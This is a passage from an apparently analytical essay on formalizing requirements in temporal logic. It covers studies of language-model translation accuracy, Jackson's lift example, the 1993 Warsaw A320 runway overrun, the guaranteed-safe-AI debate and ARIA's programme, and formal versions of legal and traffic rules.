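Here a means that the automatic setting is active, e that EMCON is in force, h that HERO is in force, and p that the system permits an override. The formula does not restrict overrides during EMCON, although it looks like a faithful copy of the sentence. An implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. During EMCON, e is true, so the left side is false and the implication holds whether or not p is true.

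The table lists the cases in which the automatic setting is active, assuming that nothing changes from one step to the next, so X makes no difference.

| EMCON or HERO in force (e ∨ h) | Override permitted (p) | Implication in the formula | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | true | met |
| no | no | false | broken |
| yes | yes | **true** | **broken** |
| yes | no | true | met |

In the third row, the system permits an override while radio emissions could be dangerous, and the formula allows this. The formula is therefore too loose in the case that the word "except" is meant to cover.

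The sentence contains both a permission and a ban, and the model wrote only the permission. The repair is to add the ban:

G ((a ∧ ¬e ∧ ¬h) → p) ∧ G ((e ∨ h) → ¬p)

This version also drops the X. If the X stayed, the two halves would conflict whenever EMCON began. In the step before that, the first half would require the system to permit an override at the next step, when the second half would forbid it. A reviewer who added the missing ban but kept the X would therefore turn a formula that is too loose into one that no system could satisfy.

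Writing the formula doesn't require knowing what HERO stands for, because "allowed except during" has the same logic whether the subject is munitions or library opening hours. That knowledge would help a reader see why the ban matters.

### One user talks and the others listen

Requirement 8 is about a call in which only the user who started it can talk, while other users "can only listen". Many answers covered the talker and forgot the listeners, or the reverse. LTL has no way to write "every other user", so a translator has to name them. With three users, the formula for a call that user 1 started could be this:

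G (call₁ → (talk₁ ∧ ¬talk₂ ∧ ¬talk₃ ∧ listen₂ ∧ listen₃))

Calls that users 2 and 3 start need separate formulas. The shorter formula G (call₁ → talk₁) is true of the intended system, but it also allows everyone to talk at once.

For requirement 6, the models usually misjudged what an implication rules out. For requirement 8, they left out people whom the sentence explicitly mentions. Neither mistake comes from a lack of knowledge about telephones. Someone who pictured an actual call would probably notice the missing people, but so would someone who checked the sentence clause by clause.

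### Which errors could come from missing knowledge

Newcomb and Ochoa counted 137 faults, with more than one in some formulas, and sorted them into nine types. The last column gives a judgement about whether ignorance of the subject could plausibly explain each type.

| Fault | Count | Could ignorance of the subject explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the requirement is missing | 32 | Hardly, since the words were in the sentence |
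| A proposition is badly formulated | 29 | Sometimes |
| The formula can be true when the requirement is broken | 23 | No |
| A temporal operator is missing | 18 | Sometimes, if the translator doesn't know that a response takes time |
| A proposition is defined but never used | 12 | No |
| A proposition is phrased negatively | 8 | No |
| The formula adds an implication that the requirement lacks | 7 | Sometimes |
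| An operator is misused | 6 | No |
| The syntax is wrong | 2 | No |

Even if ignorance caused every fault marked "sometimes", it would explain only 54 of the 137, and the true number is probably much lower. The researchers' main complaint about propositions is that models packed several conditions into one, or invented a separate proposition for "connection unsuccessful" instead of negating "connection successful". These are poor habits in logic, but some of them don't change the meaning, so the accuracy figures slightly understate how often the models got the meaning right.

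The researchers compared each formula with its sentence, so the experiment measures how well models write down what a sentence contains. If a sentence omitted a condition that any radio engineer would have added, a formula that omitted it too would count as correct. This is the right test for this step, but it doesn't show that knowledge of the subject is unimportant to translation as a whole.

### Newer models

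*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests translation on sentences with no subject matter, where knowledge of the world can't help. One program generated 1,475 formulas about propositions called prop_1, prop_2 and so on, and a second put them into stilted English. Three language models then reworded the results. Given a few examples, Claude Opus 4.7 recovered an equivalent formula 69% of the time and GPT-5.5 67% of the time. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew larger and more deeply nested.

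These figures probably make the logic look harder than it usually is. Random formulas are much stranger than the ones engineers write, and some had nine temporal operators nested inside each other. Such formulas are hard to express in English. Even "Prop_1 holds until prop_2 holds or prop_3 holds" has two readings, depending on where the brackets go. The researchers reviewed the reworded sentences that every model had failed on and rewrote 29% of all the rewordings, which raised the average score by about ten points. The English wording may also have caused some of the remaining failures.

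In *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications*, Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues (2026) kept the subject matter but used a very restricted formal language. Gemini 3.1 Pro translated requirements on service and factory robots into queries for a model checker, most of them for the probability that something happens within a time limit. The model checker accepted 95.8% of the queries, but only 77.8% had the correct meaning. So even with a simple formal language and a recent model, about one query in five was wrong, and most of the wrong ones were grammatical.

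All these models now have successors, which would probably score higher. Across the studies, general models fairly consistently write ordinary formulas well but make mistakes with negation, exceptions and nesting, where broad knowledge of the world helps little.

### Nearly every narrow translator started out general

Almost none of the recent systems that look narrow really are, so they don't show that a narrow system is enough for this step. LTLGuard runs on general language models. NL2CTL uses T5, which was trained on ordinary web text before it was trained on logic. Larger language models generated the logic training examples and pick out the propositions. Schön and colleagues' classifier can only output formulas, but it began as a general-purpose model for reading text. AeroReq2LTL, ARTEMIS and Ma and colleagues' Req2LTL all use a general model to fill in a structure before applying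 fixed rules. When such a system succeeds, nobody can tell how much of the success comes from its special design and how much from its earlier general training.

Two kinds of result avoid this problem. The first comes from tools such as FRET, which convert structured English into formulas without general knowledge, but only because people have already interpreted the requirements. The second comes from ARSENAL, whose parser and dictionary cover ordinary English but which has no facts about incubators or trains beyond the terms that people list for it. ARSENAL is therefore the best available evidence on what a narrow system can do with free English, and it did only moderately well. It is also more than ten years old, and few people have tried to improve on it since language models arrived.

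ARSENAL mostly lacked knowledge of English, so general training may help mainly by supplying that. The placeholder experiments fit this explanation. In *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, Meng, Lorch and colleagues describe a method used at GE Aerospace that separates a requirement's terms from its logical structure. Their system turns "If you are born, then eventually you will die" into "If [P1], then eventually [P2]", translates that, and then puts the terms back, so the language model's choice of operator doesn't depend on what the terms mean.

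A model that translates sentences with placeholders has still read about lifts, tenants and death, and it may have learned "unless" and "except" from sentences about such things. To find out, someone would have to train a model that knows English well and very little else. It isn't clear that this is possible, since people learn what "unless" means partly from cases where they know what happened. The question may not matter much in practice, because a small pretrained model takes little compute to run. It matters more to someone who wants to avoid trusting a broadly knowledgeable system, but that person can still have people write structured English.

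### What the theorem about general agents proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. If a good translator counts as a general agent, the theorem seems to imply that it needs a world model too.

The theorem concerns an agent that observes the state of its environment, receives a goal and chooses actions. The environment has finitely many states, and an action a in state s leads to state s′ with some fixed probability P. The goals are sequences of up to n smaller goals, such as "reach this state, then that one", or choices between such sequences. The agent has to succeed with at least 1 − δ times the probability that the best possible agent would achieve. Richens and colleagues show that anyone who can watch the agent's choices can then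 calculate an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most this:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an optimal agent (δ = 0) and an event with probability ½, the error is at most 0.1 if n is 51 and at most 0.01 if n is 5,001.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that sometimes opens, and an experimenter gives it a choice between two goals. It can press a red button and then push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens at most 60 times, or it can press a blue button and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than 60 times. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. The experimenter repeats this with other numbers in place of 60. If the robot switches from blue to red at around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time. The robot never stated this probability, but it could not have chosen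 well without equivalent information.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the original theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe, which removes two of the more obvious objections to it. The paper also shows that a smaller range of goals is enough.

The theorem by Richens and colleagues still doesn't settle whether a translator needs a general world model. They write the agent's goals in a fragment of LTL, so the translation is done before the agent starts. The theorem is about acting successfully on a formula, whereas a translator has to produce the formula from a sentence. A translator doesn't push the door, and it can write a correct formula without information about how often the door opens.

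The theorem's "world model" is also only a table of probabilities for one environment, which had 20 states in the researchers' experiments. An agent could satisfy the theorem and know nothing about anything outside that environment. Richens and colleagues also prove that a competent agent needs no such model if it pursues only goals it can achieve with its next action.

The theorem might apply to a translator if it is treated as an agent whose environment consists of text and the people who read it, and if it could reliably achieve long sequences of goals in that environment. But the model it would have to contain would predict readers' reactions, and need not include anything about lifts or radio emissions.

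Schön and colleagues' robot shows that translating a requirement into a formula can be separate from computing the robot's actions. The method they have in mind computes those actions from the formula and an explicit description of how the robot moves. That description corresponds to the world model in the theorem, and the translator never uses it.

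## Stating the facts about physical surroundings

Someone still has to describe how the robot moves, and even a perfect formula won't prevent a collision if that description is wrong. The same is true of the environment assumptions (the E in E, S ⊢ R) for any machine that acts on physical things.

### A lift that stops in the wrong place

Jackson gives numbers for the lift. Three facts about the equipment make up for the controller's inability to measure where the car is:

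- If the motor is on and set to go up, the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
- A floor's sensor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below that floor and 0.25 inches above it.
- If the controller switches the motor off while the car is rising, the car travels another 8 inches and halts.

The specification is to run the motor upwards until the sensor comes on and then switch it off. Measured from floor level, the car halts here:

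−8.25 + 8 = −0.25

The car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor, which few passengers would notice. If the car is required to stop within a quarter of an inch of the floor, that requirement follows from the specification and these facts.

Suppose the brake has worn and the car now travels 10 inches after the motor stops. The controller behaves as before, so it still meets its specification, and a proof that it does so is still valid. But the car stops at −8.25 + 10 = +1.75 inches, high enough above the floor to trip someone.

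For any stopping distance d, the car halts at d − 8.25, so the requirement holds only if d is between 8 and 8.5 inches. Jackson's figure of 8 is at the edge of that range, so a car that travelled 7.9 inches would break the requirement. The people who maintain the brake need to know this range, but nobody needs it to translate the English sentence.

Writing down E can also show that no program could satisfy a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This is easy to formalize, but a translator who delivered only the formula would be giving the programmers an impossible task, because an ordinary lift can't detect which passenger pressed which button or who has just left. The customer would have to buy more equipment or drop the requirement.

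### Nine seconds in Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 landed in Warsaw in heavy rain with 70 people on board. The Airbus A320 ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment and caught fire. A passenger and one of the pilots died.

*Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) explains how the aircraft was supposed to slow down after landing. Besides wheel brakes, it had thrust reversers on the engines and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that reduce lift and so put more weight on the wheels. Computers blocked the reversers until the shock absorbers on both main landing gears had compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. The spoilers could deploy under the same condition or when the wheels on both sides were turning faster than 72 knots. The pilots could not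 override either rule.

Such rules exist because reverse thrust is especially dangerous in the air. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, uses this accident to illustrate Jackson's scheme, with a simplified rule based on wheel rotation. With the A320's actual rule for the reversers, the scheme looks like this:

- **Requirement: G (available ↔ on_runway).** Reverse thrust is available when the aircraft is on the runway and at no other time.
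- **Specification: G (available ↔ (left ∧ right)).** Reverse thrust is available exactly when the left and right shock absorbers have both compressed.
- **Environment assumption: G ((left ∧ right) ↔ on_runway).** Both shock absorbers have compressed exactly when the aircraft is on the runway.

The requirement follows from the specification and the assumption together. The aircraft met the specification throughout the landing, but the flight recorder's timings show that the assumption was false for nine seconds.

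| Seconds after first contact | Metres along the 2,800 m runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | The right main gear touches |
| 3 | 1,030 | The nose gear touches |
| 4 | 1,110 | The pilots select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,530 | The left main gear touches |
| 11 | 1,680 | The spoilers are fully out |
| 14 | 1,900 | The reversers reach full power |
| 31 | 2,800 | The aircraft leaves the runway |

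Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the pilots approached faster than usual, as their manual allowed. They also banked to the right to counter a crosswind, and the wheels on one side touched down first.

At that speed the wings were still carrying most of the weight. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 149 knots, roughly the speed when the nose gear touched, the wings supported 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. Compressing both shock absorbers takes at least 12.6 tonnes, 6.3 on each. So even an aircraft with level wings would have rolled along the runway with its reversers blocked for about four seconds, by Leyman's estimate.

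The spoilers' alternative condition failed for a related reason. Worn tyres with little weight on them slid over the standing water and didn't spin up to speed. Engineers often rely on two ways to detect something, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the usual calculation. If two components each fail at most once in n uses, and they fail independently, both fail together at most once in n² uses. Two such sensors that each fail once in 1,000 landings would fail together once in a million. But independence is an environment assumption too, and it was false in Warsaw, where excess speed and a wet runway defeated both conditions at once.

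Only half of the assumption about the shock absorbers failed. If both had compressed, the aircraft was on the runway, so the rule still guarded against reverse thrust in the air. But the aircraft could be on the runway before both had compressed, which made the specification too strict.

The investigators put less blame on the rule than on the crew's decisions, which they listed first. The pilots had landed too fast and with a tailwind well above the 10-knot limit, when they could still have broken off the landing. The aircraft's design and gaps in its manual came second. Leyman's calculations suggest that the aircraft needed 3,160 m to stop under the actual conditions and would have needed 2,745 m, just inside the runway, without the delay. Keeping to Lufthansa's speed limit would have reduced the distance to 2,700 m even with the delay. Leyman's discussion gives 2,510 m for a different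 braking rule, but in the accompanying table that figure also assumes normal tyre grip.

### Known facts and missing ones

Writing E involves two tasks that require different kinds of knowledge. The first is recording known facts about a bounded device, such as the lift's stopping distance, which the manufacturer can supply and a technician can remeasure. A form would be enough to collect these facts, and a narrow tool could turn the completed form into formulas.

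The other task is to notice that an unlisted fact matters. In Warsaw, the relevant fact was one every aeronautical engineer knows, that a fast aircraft puts less weight on its wheels. But the problem became visible only when someone compared the braking rules with the instructions for pilots. Lufthansa's manual let pilots add up to 20 knots to the normal approach speed if they expected windshear, while Airbus's allowed 15. Leyman calculated that the braking rules worked up to 23 knots above the normal approach speed. That left Lufthansa's pilots a margin of 3 knots, in winds that might reach 30 knots.

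This somewhat supports the case for broad knowledge, because a person who knew only landing gear or only flight procedures could easily have missed the conflict. But the knowledge was all within aviation, so a panel of specialists could have supplied it if someone had got them to compare their documents. A language model that had read both documents could also have done the arithmetic, but something would have had to prompt the calculation.

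Researchers could test whether a model notices such assumptions by using accidents that happened after its training. They would give the model and a group of engineers the documents that existed before each accident, then count how often each found the assumption that later failed. Asking a current model about the A320's braking rules would be a less fair test, because the accident is famous and almost certainly in the model's training data.

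They would also have to count false alarms. Easterbrook points out that people can probably always think of some circumstance that breaks an assumption, such as mice that stow away in the wheel compartments and use the wheels for exercise during the flight. The analyst therefore has to assess the risk of each circumstance and decide whether the specification should handle it. A model that lists 500 possibilities may well include the right one, but engineers still have to pick it out.

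### How engineers look for missing assumptions

Safety engineers have procedures for this, known as hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study, which comes from the chemical industry, a team goes through a design and combines each quantity with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late". For the lift, "more stopping distance" brings up the case where the car stops 1.75 inches too high. For the A320, "less weight on the wheels" brings up the case where the reversers are blocked.

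The guide words contain no knowledge of lifts or aircraft, and a small program could generate every combination. The people in the room have to know whether each deviation can really happen, what would cause it and how serious it would be. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment divided the work in the same way, with a form that contained nothing about meetings helping people write down conditions they already knew. The guide words have the same weakness as that form, because the team considers only the quantities on its list. If the design documents mention "landing detected" but never the weight on the wheels, no guide word will lead the team to the right question.

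Fault tree analysis works backwards from a bad outcome. If the outcome is "the aircraft does not slow down", the analyst asks what could stop the spoilers, the reversers and the brakes from working, and then what could cause each of those failures. If the same cause, such as too little weight on the wheels, appears in several branches, the safeguards aren't independent. The analyst still has to think of the cause at least once.

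Formal tools can help in a similar way, if the translator leaves the assumptions out at first. Suppose that a model checker receives the specification and the requirement for the A320's reversers, but no E. It searches for a run that satisfies this:

G (available ↔ (left ∧ right)) ∧ ¬G (available ↔ on_runway)

In one such run, the aircraft is on the runway with only the right shock absorber compressed, and reverse thrust is unavailable. This is what happened in the Warsaw landing, and the tool can find it without any information about wind or rain. In another run, both shock absorbers compress in flight and reverse thrust becomes available. To rule out these runs, somebody has to add both halves of the assumption, which other people can then read and question.

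Because the requirement must follow from E and S alone, any gap in the argument shows up as a run that somebody has to rule out. The translator therefore doesn't have to think of every assumption unaided. This seems to me the narrow approach's best answer to the problem of missing facts, but it has limits.

The added assumption can sound more obviously true than it is. Most people would accept that an aircraft on the runway has its weight on its wheels, and only a specialist is likely to ask how much weight. The runs the tool can find also depend on how the translator defines the terms. If the translator had defined "on the runway" to mean that both shock absorbers have compressed, the definition would have ruled out the run that matches the Warsaw landing. A tool given no assumptions will return many absurd runs, so the reviewers may be tired by the time they reach one that matters.

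### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about whether these methods can extend from a single device to the surroundings of a powerful AI system. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes that such systems should come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which takes three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world outside it.
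- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that the system meets the safety specification according to the world model. The evidence may be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

The world model is part of E, and the safety specification is a requirement, despite its name, since it concerns effects in the world.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such a guarantee, because the results only carry over if the future resembles the tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, it probably fails less than once per million miles on the same roads. But other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Jackson similarly says that E has to describe the surroundings as they will be after the machine arrives. A world model therefore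 has to predict the drivers' new habits too, though critics can at least examine the prediction because it is written down.

The paper also cites bridges as a historical comparison. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is good evidence that people can describe some physical things well enough to rely on the results. But bridges are a favourable case, because they stay in place and engineers have seen many fail.

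Under the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover all potential future effects that are relevant to the safety specification, which is more than bridge builders need. A team might identify these effects for a lift in a few meetings, but for an AI system that advises millions of people, noticing every relevant effect is most of the problem.

### Can anyone describe the world well enough?

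Critics of the proposal object that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody has an adequate symbolic description of the physical world. They point out that despite huge investment, self-driving cars come without any proof that they won't crash. Engineers formally verified software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this covered faults inside the program and guaranteed nothing about the landing. The critics expect safety to be even harder to prove for the most worrying uses of AI. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, for example, someone would have to predict what it does inside a human body, which is far beyond current simulations. They add that even with a perfect set of physical laws, predictions would require detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

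Defenders reply that a model can be true without being exact. It may include only the claim that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. If the model allows everything that could happen, and perhaps more, whatever people prove from it also holds in the world. Such a conservative model doesn't need complete measurements. Defenders also favour bounded settings, where a model can ignore most small-scale detail. They recommend monitoring the system while it runs and switching to a simpler backup if the observations don't fit the model.

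Suppose the engineers use a conservative model of the lift, trusting only that its stopping distance is between 7 and 10 inches. The car then halts somewhere between 1.25 inches low and 1.75 inches high, so they can prove that it stops within 2 inches of the floor, but not that it stops within a quarter of an inch. A wider range is more likely to be true but supports weaker conclusions, so the engineers have to find out whether any range is both safe to believe and narrow enough to be useful. The range also doesn't cover a snapped cable unless somebody has allowed for one.

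Monitoring can catch some of these errors. A car that travels more than 8.5 inches passes the top of the sensor's range, so the sensor turns off again and the controller can detect the overshoot without measuring it. The controller could then keep the doors shut. But a car that travels only 6 inches stops 2.25 inches too low with the sensor still on, and the controller cannot detect the error. A backup can fail in the same way. The Warsaw pilots could have abandoned the landing, but the bounce of the right landing gear misled them into thinking both sides were down.

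The guarantee depends on E, and the monitor checks part of E. That makes it a weak objection to say, as some critics do, that nobody would need a monitor if the guarantee were real. The objection does suggest that "guaranteed" is a misleading word to use with the public.

In the DNA example, the two sides are mostly discussing different requirements. The defenders' requirement is that a synthesiser provably refuses to make certain known pathogens. Proving that a program compares each order correctly with a list takes hardly any knowledge of biology. But biologists have to write the list, and the synthesiser could still make a dangerous sequence that nobody listed. The proof is worth having, but it falls well short of showing that the machine can't cause harm.

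The critics also argue that if proofs about physical systems were practical, valuable examples would already exist. AI's recent progress weakens this argument for software, where the main obstacle was the labour of writing proofs, but much less for physical systems, where people also have to find out whether the assumptions are true. The defenders expect AI to help build the models, and it probably will. But the verifier assumes that E is true, so if an AI writes E, people would have to check it or trust the AI.

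A harder complaint to answer is that supporters tend to cite closed, well-understood settings to show that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of very general AI to show that it is important. The published reply accepts part of this by presenting the approach as a way to use powerful AI safely in particular settings, not as a complete solution. For a lift, a railway signal or perhaps a power grid, the supporters have the better case. But for an AI system that talks freely with people, nobody has shown what a conservative model of those people would look like or how to specify harm to them.

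### Where the UK's programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on the question through its Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, with a "gatekeeper" that checks the AI's outputs against a world model.

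The plan has since changed a lot. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so the programme no longer needed to pay a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that funding just before applications closed. It also widened the programme's scope from controlling physical systems to include verifying software and hardware.

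Ammann, the programme's new director, set out the revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. ARIA has moved the £18 million for specialised models into tools for writing, storing and checking formal models and proofs. Ammann also gives a political reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Neither reason is that physical systems are too hard to model. But the first applications are in cybersecurity, and physical systems such as power grids and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature.

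The new plan also treats E as a job for people. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then audit carefully. The programme includes developing tools to help them, for instance by pointing out edge cases and hidden assumptions.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Red teams will then attack the software to find its weaknesses. This is a sensible way to look for missing assumptions, because attackers have no reason to respect the assumptions in the proof. Encouragingly, verified software in an earlier American programme withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board.

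Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control use. Its assumptions about its environment would concern messages and attackers, so it could protect a power grid without a model of the grid. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time for the physical systems that are supposed to come next.

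## Formalizing rules about people

Measurement can settle a doubt about a lift's stopping distance, but not about whether a landlord repaired a boiler within a reasonable time, because "reasonable" depends on what people expect of each other and on how courts have settled earlier disputes. "Consent" and "harm" also depend on social practice, as does "safe distance", even though it seems purely physical.

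The logic of such requirements is often simple. A small tool could translate the one about the boiler into G (reported → repaired_in_reasonable_time). All the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a repair and how long is reasonable.

### Vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in 1958, a rule that forbids taking vehicles into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. He thought every general word has a core of settled cases and a fringe of doubtful ones, and later called this feature of rules "open texture".

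Open texture differs from the ambiguity of "remove duplicates", where the author often knows which reading is right. The people who banned vehicles may never have thought about electric toy cars. Hart argued that they also hadn't decided how much quiet they would give up to let children play with these cars.

A translator formalizing a rule that bans vehicles from a park has three options. A list of banned vehicles, such as cars, lorries and motorcycles, becomes too loose when someone invents a noisy machine that isn't on it. A broad definition, such as anything with wheels, is too strict because it also covers prams. The translator can also leave "vehicle" undefined and name someone, such as the park keeper, to judge each case. None of these options requires much logic, and the third doesn't require the translator to know anything about vehicles.

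### Citizens and taxpayers

The third option helps to explain an early success of narrow formalization. In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues published "The British Nationality Act as a logic program", which put a large part of the 1981 Act into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules. The Act's first rule makes a person born in the UK a citizen if a parent is a citizen or settled there at the time. Leaving out the name of each section, it looks roughly like this:

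citizen(x) ← born_in_UK(x, t) ∧ after(t, commencement) ∧ parent(y, x) ∧ (citizen_at(y, t) ∨ settled_at(y, t))

The arrow means "if", and commencement is the date the Act took effect. The rule needs no theory of nationality, because the Act defines many of its own terms, including parenthood. A father originally counted as a parent only if he was married to the mother, and Parliament changed this for children born from July 2006. Under the original definition, someone who relied on general knowledge of fathers instead of reading the Act carefully would have made a mistake.

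The Act also contains open-textured terms. Applicants for naturalisation must be of "good character", which no Prolog rule can define. But the test under the Act is whether the Home Secretary is satisfied that an applicant meets the requirements, so a translator can write "the Home Secretary is satisfied" as an atomic proposition and leave the judgement to the minister, as Parliament did.

Naturalisation also shows how easily a translator can confuse permission with obligation. The Home Secretary "may, if he thinks fit" grant a certificate to an applicant who qualifies. Translating this as G (qualifies → granted) turns his discretion into a duty. LTL has no operator for permission, because its formulas describe what happens in a run, not what people are allowed to do. *Closing the Loop* (2026) therefore proposes a formal language for law with separate types for obligation, permission and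 prohibition.

That language extends Catala, which Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko introduced in 2021 for translating tax and benefits law into programs. In their proposed method, a lawyer and a programmer work through the statute together, writing the code for each passage beside its text. They used it on French family benefits and found a bug in the official implementation.

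Catala suits statutes because they usually state a general rule first and put the exceptions elsewhere. In ordinary logic, "everyone pays the tax" and "charities do not pay the tax" contradict each other if any charity exists. Catala lets users mark the second rule as an exception, which overrides the first whenever it applies. If two exceptions apply and the law doesn't rank them, the program reports a conflict instead of silently choosing one.

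The lawyer still supplies the knowledge of what the law means. *Law And Order* (2026) notes that such work relies largely on formalizations that people write. Its own system corrects programs for tax forms by running them on test cases where the correct value of every cell is known. But someone must decide whether a dinner was a business expense before entering its cost on the form.

### A safe distance on the motorway

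Traffic law mixes physics with social practice. Under section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations, the distance to the vehicle in front must, as a rule, be "large enough to allow stopping behind it even if it brakes suddenly". Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, translated this and other motorway rules in 2020, using German law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first rewrote each rule in more precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could assess it, and then put it into metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to operators like those of LTL. With shorter names, the formula for safe distance is this:

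G ((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0, t_c] (cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in)) → safe_distance)

O[0, t_c] means "at some moment in the last t_c seconds", and P means "at the previous step". The expression cut_in ∧ P ¬cut_in is therefore true exactly when another car starts to cut in. The full formula means that the automated car must keep a safe distance from any car ahead in its lane, unless that car began cutting in within about the last t_c seconds.

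| What the legal sentence leaves open | How the translation fills it | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a driver breaks the rule when another car cuts in | No violation for t_c seconds | Probably the researchers or their lawyers, since the only sources they cite for this rule are section 4(1) and the Vienna Convention |
| How long the driver has to restore the distance | A predefined time, t_c | The researchers |
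| How far is "large enough" | A calculation from both cars' speeds | Engineers, who must also choose a reaction time and braking rates |

The words "as a rule" allow for exceptions without listing any. The exception for cutting in is sensible, because otherwise a careful driver would break the law whenever another car cut in too closely. But the formula places no requirement on the automated car during those t_c seconds, so the car may even speed up towards the other one, as long as the distance is safe again at the end.

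The distance itself can come from a standard calculation. Suppose the car behind travels at speed v, reacts after t seconds and then brakes at rate a, while the car in front travels at speed u and brakes at rate b. If the car behind brakes no harder than the one in front, it needs a gap of at least this:

d = vt + v²/(2a) − u²/(2b)

If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel. An automated car that reacts in half a second then needs a gap of 15 metres. If it can brake only at 8 m/s² while the car in front brakes at 10 m/s², it needs about 11 metres more. *SanDRA* (2025), which uses the same legal rule to check an automated car's decisions, also uses a reaction time to calculate the safe distance.

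*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) formalized the same sentence differently. Because its data came from American roads, it used a three-second gap recommended in the United States. At 30 metres per second, that gap is 90 metres, six times the first figure. At that speed, a car 50 metres behind another would satisfy the first version and violate the second.

On average, the drivers in that data fell short of the three-second gap by about 10%. This could mean they were driving dangerously or that three seconds was more than the situation required. More observations of drivers would not settle which, because the legal rule is about how people should drive.

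Maierhofer and colleagues suggest that traffic rules are vague partly because courts have to judge cases with little evidence, whereas automated cars record everything around them. Better records make an exact rule easier to apply, but someone still has to choose the rule. In a later paper, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff list nine formalizations of traffic rules and report that only two took court decisions and feedback from lawyers into account.

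### Language models and driving law

Recent experiments have tested language models on this task. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn et al., 2026) used 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. GPT-4.1 translated each rule into Prolog with the help of 60 predefined terms. With 19 worked examples in the prompt, it got 12 of the 20 right. Another prompt had no examples but told the model to identify who must do what, describe the traffic scene, including the rule's unstated assumptions, and only then write the code. With this prompt, the model got 15 right, correcting four of its earlier failures but making one new error.

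The added facts were ones every driver knows, such as that a solid white line separates opposing traffic. This is some evidence that broad knowledge helps, but the second prompt also gave the model more reasoning steps, and a difference of three rules is small.

For open-textured phrases, the model wrote terms such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without specifying a number. Zin and colleagues treat this as a limitation, since a car can't execute the rule. But the translation is faithful because the original rule contains no number either, and a model that invented one would have added a requirement to the law.

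Every version failed on the rule that a pedestrian crossing a road with a solid white line "may trust" that no vehicle is coming from the left in the oncoming lane. "May overtake" permits an action, but "may trust" presumably matters mainly for deciding who is to blame after an accident, so a translator has to know what courts use such rules for. Zin and colleagues graded whole rules, so their results don't show how often the model confused permission with obligation.

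Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSTAR*, tried formalizing a much larger text, 108 sections of Virginia's driving code averaging 273 words each. Several language models generate formulas, a program finds runs on which the formulas give different results, and the models revise their formulas until the formulas converge. The Virginia text was far harder than the usual tests. Before any revision, four models' formulas had the same meaning for 87% of a set of short robot instructions but only 25% of the Virginia sections.

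No correct formulas existed for comparison, so for each final formula, the researchers took one run that it forbids and judged whether that run broke the law. It did for 89 of the 106 sections they assessed (84%). This test can reveal a formula that is too strict but not one that is too loose, because it includes no runs that the formula allows.

One of the formulas they present as a success has exactly that problem. When an emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on, drivers must pull over as quickly as conditions permit and stay there until it has passed, unless a police officer directs otherwise. Simplified, the formula is this:

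G ((siren ∧ ¬officer) → F (stopped ∧ ((stopped U (¬siren ∨ officer)) ∨ G stopped)))

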